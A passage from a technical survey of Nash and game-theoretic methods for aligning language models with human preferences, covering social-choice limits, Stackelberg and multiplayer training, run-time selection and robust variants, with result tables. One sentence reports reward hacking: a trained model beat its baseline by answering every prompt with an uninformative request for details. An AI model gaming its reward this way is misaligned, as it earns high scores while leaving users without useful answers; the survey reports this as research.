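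With two responses, this policy produces each one as often as people prefer it, so a response that 51% prefer appears 51% of the time. The standard payoff cannot achieve this, because Bradley–Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner.

They prove that no smooth function of the win rate can always make the target the only equilibrium either. The proof assumes that the payoff for two different responses depends only on the ratio of their target probabilities, that the payoff for two identical responses is constant, and that neither payoff depends on the total number of responses.

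The last condition is essential. If there are $n$ possible responses, a payoff of $-\pi^*(y')/\pi^*(y)$ when the two responses differ and $n-1$ when they are identical works, and gives the target policy an expected payoff of exactly zero against every response. But for a language model, $n$ is extremely large and nobody knows its value.

The theorem covers games without a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, ordinary RLHF, which involves no game, can match preferences exactly in a special case. If the reference policy gives every response the same probability and the KL weight is 1, the RLHF optimum is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. This is why the best policy in the first section's example suggested coffee 73% of the time when 73% of people preferred it. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so Xiao and colleagues modified the RLHF objective to match preferences.

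### Fair representation as a separate objective

One response to these limits is that proportional representation was never the aim. Maura-Rivero and colleagues want the model to give the majority's choice when there is one and to randomise only when majorities conflict. Liu and colleagues add that a policy limited to a single response does better to choose a Condorcet winner than the response with the highest fitted reward. Both positions are reasonable, but they are arguments for majority rule rather than for diversity.

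The two aims are incompatible in the 40–35–25 population. A policy that gives each response in proportion to its first-choice support (40% A, 35% B and 25% C) loses 53% of the time to one that always gives A. The equilibrium is unique here, so any other set of probabilities loses to some opponent.

Proportional representation also needs more information than pairwise win rates contain. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is evenly split, and B is nobody's favourite. Now suppose half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair is still evenly split, but B is the favourite of half the population and A is nobody's. A method that uses only win rates must treat the two populations identically, so it cannot represent both correctly.

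Some researchers therefore replace the single policy or reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a method that learns a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed win rates. For the 40–35–25 population, three reward models, one for each group, reproduce the cycle exactly. Developers can train a policy on each one, and the system can then pick a policy at random, show several answers side by side, or use the policy that best fits the user. Other methods learn an adjustment for each user, which risks showing people only what they already agree with.

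Better data would make more objectives possible. Suppose one response gives everyone a satisfaction of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would consider the first fairer. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, one comparison per person is not enough to tell these responses apart, but two per person are enough to identify the different groups of people under mild assumptions. Asking people to pick the best of three responses has a similar benefit.

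A full ranking contains even more of this information, because it records many related choices by the same person. Splitting rankings into pairs and pooling them, as in InstructGPT, discards the record of which choices came from the same person. Fitting a single set of Plackett–Luce scores to everyone's rankings does not recover the groups either, since it treats their disagreement as noise.

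## Changing the game with a second mover, more players or run-time search

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium policy randomises, so someone who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider this undesirable where consistency matters. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* that training against a single opponent explores too little and can make the policy oscillate. Both teams keep the preference model but change the game. Work from 2026 goes further by giving the user several responses, solving the game at run time or allowing for errors in the preference model.

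### A leader and a follower

In the usual preference game, neither policy sees the other's response before choosing its own. In Stackelberg learning, they take turns. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower reads the prompt and the answer, then tries to write something better. The leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

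Here $\pi$ is the leader and $\omega$ the follower, and in practice each also pays a KL penalty. In the 40–35–25 population, against the follower's best reply, the leader wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always picks A. Randomising would not help, since the follower sees the actual response before replying. Every user therefore gets A first. But the leader loses the equilibrium's guarantee, since a policy that always gives C beats it 60% of the time.

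With KL penalties, the leader randomises again. If both penalty weights are 0.1 and the reference policies give each response a third of the time, the leader gives A 50% of the time, B 35% and C 15%. At 0.001, the weight Pásztor and colleagues used in their main experiments, the leader would give A practically every time.

Voting theorists call the leader's strategy the minimax rule. Its serious flaw is that it can choose an answer that loses to every other. In the last section's example, A, B and C form a cycle with 70% majorities, and each beats D 51% of the time. D's worst defeat is the narrowest, so the leader always gives D, while the Nash equilibrium never does. The follower would replace D, but a user who reads only the first answer would still get it.

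### Asking for another answer

The follower can also revise its own answers, so a user who dislikes one can ask for another. This is useful because training aims at the preferences of a whole population, which can differ from those of any one user.

Suppose the three groups are equal in size. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, so three draws include a user's favourite with probability $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%. The follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A, so every user sees their favourite within three responses, whichever comes first.

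| Draws | Equilibrium, equal groups | Leader and follower, equal groups | Equilibrium, 40–35–25 | Leader and follower, 40–35–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% | 55% | 65% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The advantage comes from never repeating a response. A system that sampled from the equilibrium policy and skipped repeats would also show all three responses. When there is a Condorcet winner, the follower's best reply is to repeat it, so people who prefer something else never see their favourite.

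### How well the follower works

One network plays both roles. For the follower's turn, the prompt includes the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. At each training step, the network writes one answer in each role, the preference model compares them, and the update trains both roles. The follower's part of the update gets more weight, five times as much in the main experiments, so that the follower adapts faster than the leader. Training needs two responses per prompt, as in most Nash methods. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

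For their smaller experiments, Pásztor and colleagues built a preference model from five reward models, which scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A response's win rate was the share of the five that favoured it, with simpler and shorter responses counting as better. On 57% of prompts, a set of 20 responses contained a cycle. This is weak evidence about human preferences, because five noisy reward models ranking 20 responses will often produce a cycle by chance.

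The reward-based baseline was RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that does without a value network.

| Size of base model | Nash-MD against RLOO | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 60.7% | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 80.3% | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 82.7% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

With the smallest model, the leader tied with Nash-MD and the follower clearly beat it. The follower needed training to do this. When Nash-MD got the same instruction to improve its own answers, the new answers won only 49.3% of comparisons with the old ones. With the larger models, the leader lost to Nash-MD and the follower only tied, despite writing a second answer. The 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training ended, so a longer run might narrow the gap.

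All these figures come from the preference model used in training, which was easy to exploit. In one run with equal weight on both roles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its starting point 85% of the time by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details.

The largest experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a 70-billion-parameter judge. The independent evaluations were AlpacaEval and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions.

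| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| DPO model | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

The follower beat the DPO model only after the correction for length. It was also worse at following instructions than the model it started from. The longer prompt may be partly responsible, since the starting model's accuracy fell to 59.9% when it acted as the follower. The DPO model started from the same network and used the same prompts, but learned from stronger models' responses and judgements. The comparison included no Nash-trained model of this size. Training took about 1,300 GPU-hours, and every improved answer requires writing two answers.

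### More than one opponent

Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization (MNPO) trains a policy against several others. In one version, the opponents are earlier versions of the policy itself. The loss extends INPO's:

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_j \lambda_j \log \frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} - \delta\right)^2$$

The weights $\lambda_j$ determine how much each earlier policy counts, and $\delta$ is the target gap. INPO is the special case that uses only the current and reference policies. The current policy generates both responses in each pair. The earlier policies only score them, so they are opponents in a limited sense.

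As with two players, a game with more players is at equilibrium when no player can gain by switching policies alone. In MNPO's symmetric game, all players use the same policy at equilibrium. Wu and colleagues measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by how much one player could gain by switching away from it while the others keep it.

Adding more players does not lead to a better equilibrium. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others. If all the others use the ordinary Nash policy, this average is the win rate against that policy, which no player can raise above one half. The Nash policy is therefore also an equilibrium of the larger game. If all players start from the same policy, even the theoretical update reduces to the two-player one. Any practical benefit must come from elsewhere, such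 as smoother training from averaging over past policies.

A second version gives each player its own reward model, so the policies learn from different standards. The payoffs then no longer add up to a constant, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. This version also requires training one policy per reward model.

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge:

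| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO, past policies | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| MNPO, three reward models | 56.0% to 59.6% | 50.3% to 51.2% |

MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval was about 1 point with GPT-5-mini, 1.4 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with an older GPT-4 model. Adding a third player raised the score from 54.3% to 57.3%, and a fourth added only 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues searched for the best weights on past policies but ran INPO with its published settings, so some of the lead may come from tuning. They also highlight that MNPO was the only method to score above zero on a 2024 mathematics competition, but its score of 3.3% is one problem out of 30.

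### Giving the user several responses

Cai and Zheng use extra players for a different purpose. Their model offers $k$ responses, the opponent offers one, and the user picks a favourite from all of them. They prove that $k$ independent samples from a suitable policy win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any opponent, where a tie between identical responses counts as a win. That is 67% for two responses, 75% for three and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee more in general, because if all responses are equally good and users choose among them at random, the opponent's response is the favourite one time in $k+1$.

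Sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy gives no such guarantee. When 51% of people prefer A to B, the Nash policy gives only A, and ten copies of A still lose to B with the other 49% of users. With three samples, a policy that gives each response half the time loses to B only if the user prefers B and all three samples are A, which happens 6% of the time.

The right policy is an equilibrium of a game with $k+1$ players in which each tries to beat all the others at once. Extra players help here because each must beat the others jointly, whereas MNPO averages separate win rates. At a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same policy, so each is equally likely to produce the most preferred response and wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. No other policy can win more often against $k$ copies of the equilibrium policy, since a player would then gain by switching to it.

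For two responses, the game has three players. In the 40–35–25 population, its equilibrium is 38% A, 34% B and 28% C:

| Policy sampled twice | A | B | C | Lowest win rate against one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 30% | 74% |
| Three-player equilibrium | 38% | 34% | 28% | 82% |

The guarantee weakens if the user sees fewer responses than planned. A policy designed to give nine responses has a guaranteed win rate of only 10% when it gives one. Reading all $k$ responses must also be worth the user's time, or a separate model must choose among them, which introduces its own errors.

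Self-play can find these policies. With standard no-regret learning, the shortfall from $k/(k+1)$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, but the guarantee requires storing past policies and choosing one at random. Cai and Zheng also describe a two-player version in which the final policy converges, but with no bound on how long this takes. Estimating each update requires extra samples from the policy. Cai and Zheng have not tested the method on language models.

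### Solving the game at run time

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. Their Best-of-Nash method works in four steps:

1. Sample $N$ responses from the base model.
2. Use a preference model to compare every pair.
3. Compute the equilibrium of the game restricted to these responses, using linear programming.
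4. Draw the final response with the equilibrium probabilities.

If a sample from the 40–35–25 example lacks C, the method always gives A. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated multiplicative updates, then averages the resulting policies. Averaging is practical here because each policy is only $N$ numbers.

The guarantee depends on the preference model's typical error $\varepsilon$, measured as a root mean square over response pairs from the base model, and on $C$, which is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. Given enough samples, the strongest opponent's win rate against Best-of-Nash exceeds one half by at most $1.5\,\varepsilon C$. With three equally likely responses and an error of 5 percentage points, the bound allows the opponent to win up to 72.5% of the time, and the proof requires 45 samples. For a language model,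 $C$ is at least as large as the number of possible responses, so the bound is useless. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no run-time method can avoid this dependence on $\varepsilon C$ in the worst case.

The methods work well in practice. The experiments took 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter model, and an AI judge compared the chosen response with the dataset's reference answer. The last column gives the results of using the same comparisons to pick the response with the highest average win rate, as the Borda count does.

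| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Choosing well among 64 responses accounts for almost all the gain, and computing an equilibrium adds very little. Each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, so the differences between the last three columns are well within the noise. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8% of samples the response with the highest average win rate was also the Condorcet winner, in which case all three methods choose the same response.

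A better test compared the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data from the same starting network. With 128 candidates per prompt, Best-of-Nash scored 68.0% and choosing the candidate with the highest reward scored 64.0%. Run-time selection also beat fine-tuning a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Nash-MD, 50.5% to 41.5%, though the fine-tuning lasted only one pass through the data.

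Run-time selection repeats its computation for every prompt. Sixty-four responses require 2,016 comparisons, while a fine-tuned model writes one response and needs none. Run-time selection also cannot produce a good response that the base model almost never writes. It makes most sense when developers cannot change the model's parameters or have too few prompts to justify training.

### Allowing for errors in the preference model

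All these methods can inherit the preference model's mistakes. To guard against them, *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose both the opponent and the preference model. The adversary can change the predicted win rates as long as the total KL divergence from the original predictions is at most $\rho$. The policy maximises its worst-case result.

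The adversary needs the least budget to reverse narrow majorities. In the 40–35–25 population, erasing C's lead over A takes a budget of 0.020, compared with 0.047 for A's lead over B and 0.144 for B's lead over C. With a budget of 0.02, the adversary can reduce the ordinary equilibrium policy's worst win rate from 50% to 45%. If the true preferences are within the budget, the optimal robust policy guarantees the highest worst-case payoff of any policy.

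Finding this policy exactly can be very hard, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier game in which the adversary incurs a penalty for changing the predictions. The algorithm updates the policy, the opponent, the preference model and the penalty together. For $m$ responses, each step takes time proportional to $m^2$, but the number of steps the proof requires grows at least as fast as $1/\rho^3$ as the budget shrinks.

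The proven error bound also includes a term of at least $\rho/(4\tau)$, which disappears only under an additional condition. At $\rho = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.05$, values used in the paper's small games, this term is at least 1, which is the full range of a win rate.

Those 60 games each had three responses in a cycle with one narrow majority. Training with $\rho = 0.2$ raised the worst-case payoff by 0.031 over ordinary Nash training, which was 96% of the possible improvement. When the errors were small, with an adversary's budget of only 0.05, policies trained with a larger budget of $\rho = 0.4$ did worse than ordinary Nash training in every game.

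Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the preference model. Three AI judges not used in training compared its summaries with those of a Nash-MD model. The robust model won 49% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the training budget, and more than half in five of six cases. The robust model was also trained against a separate opponent network instead of Nash-MD's mixture, so the gain may not come from the protection against errors. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not verify the guarantees.

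PairRM's preferences formed cycles in only 1.4% of groups of three real model outputs, and the best Bradley–Terry fit differed from PairRM's win rates by an average of 3.1 percentage points.
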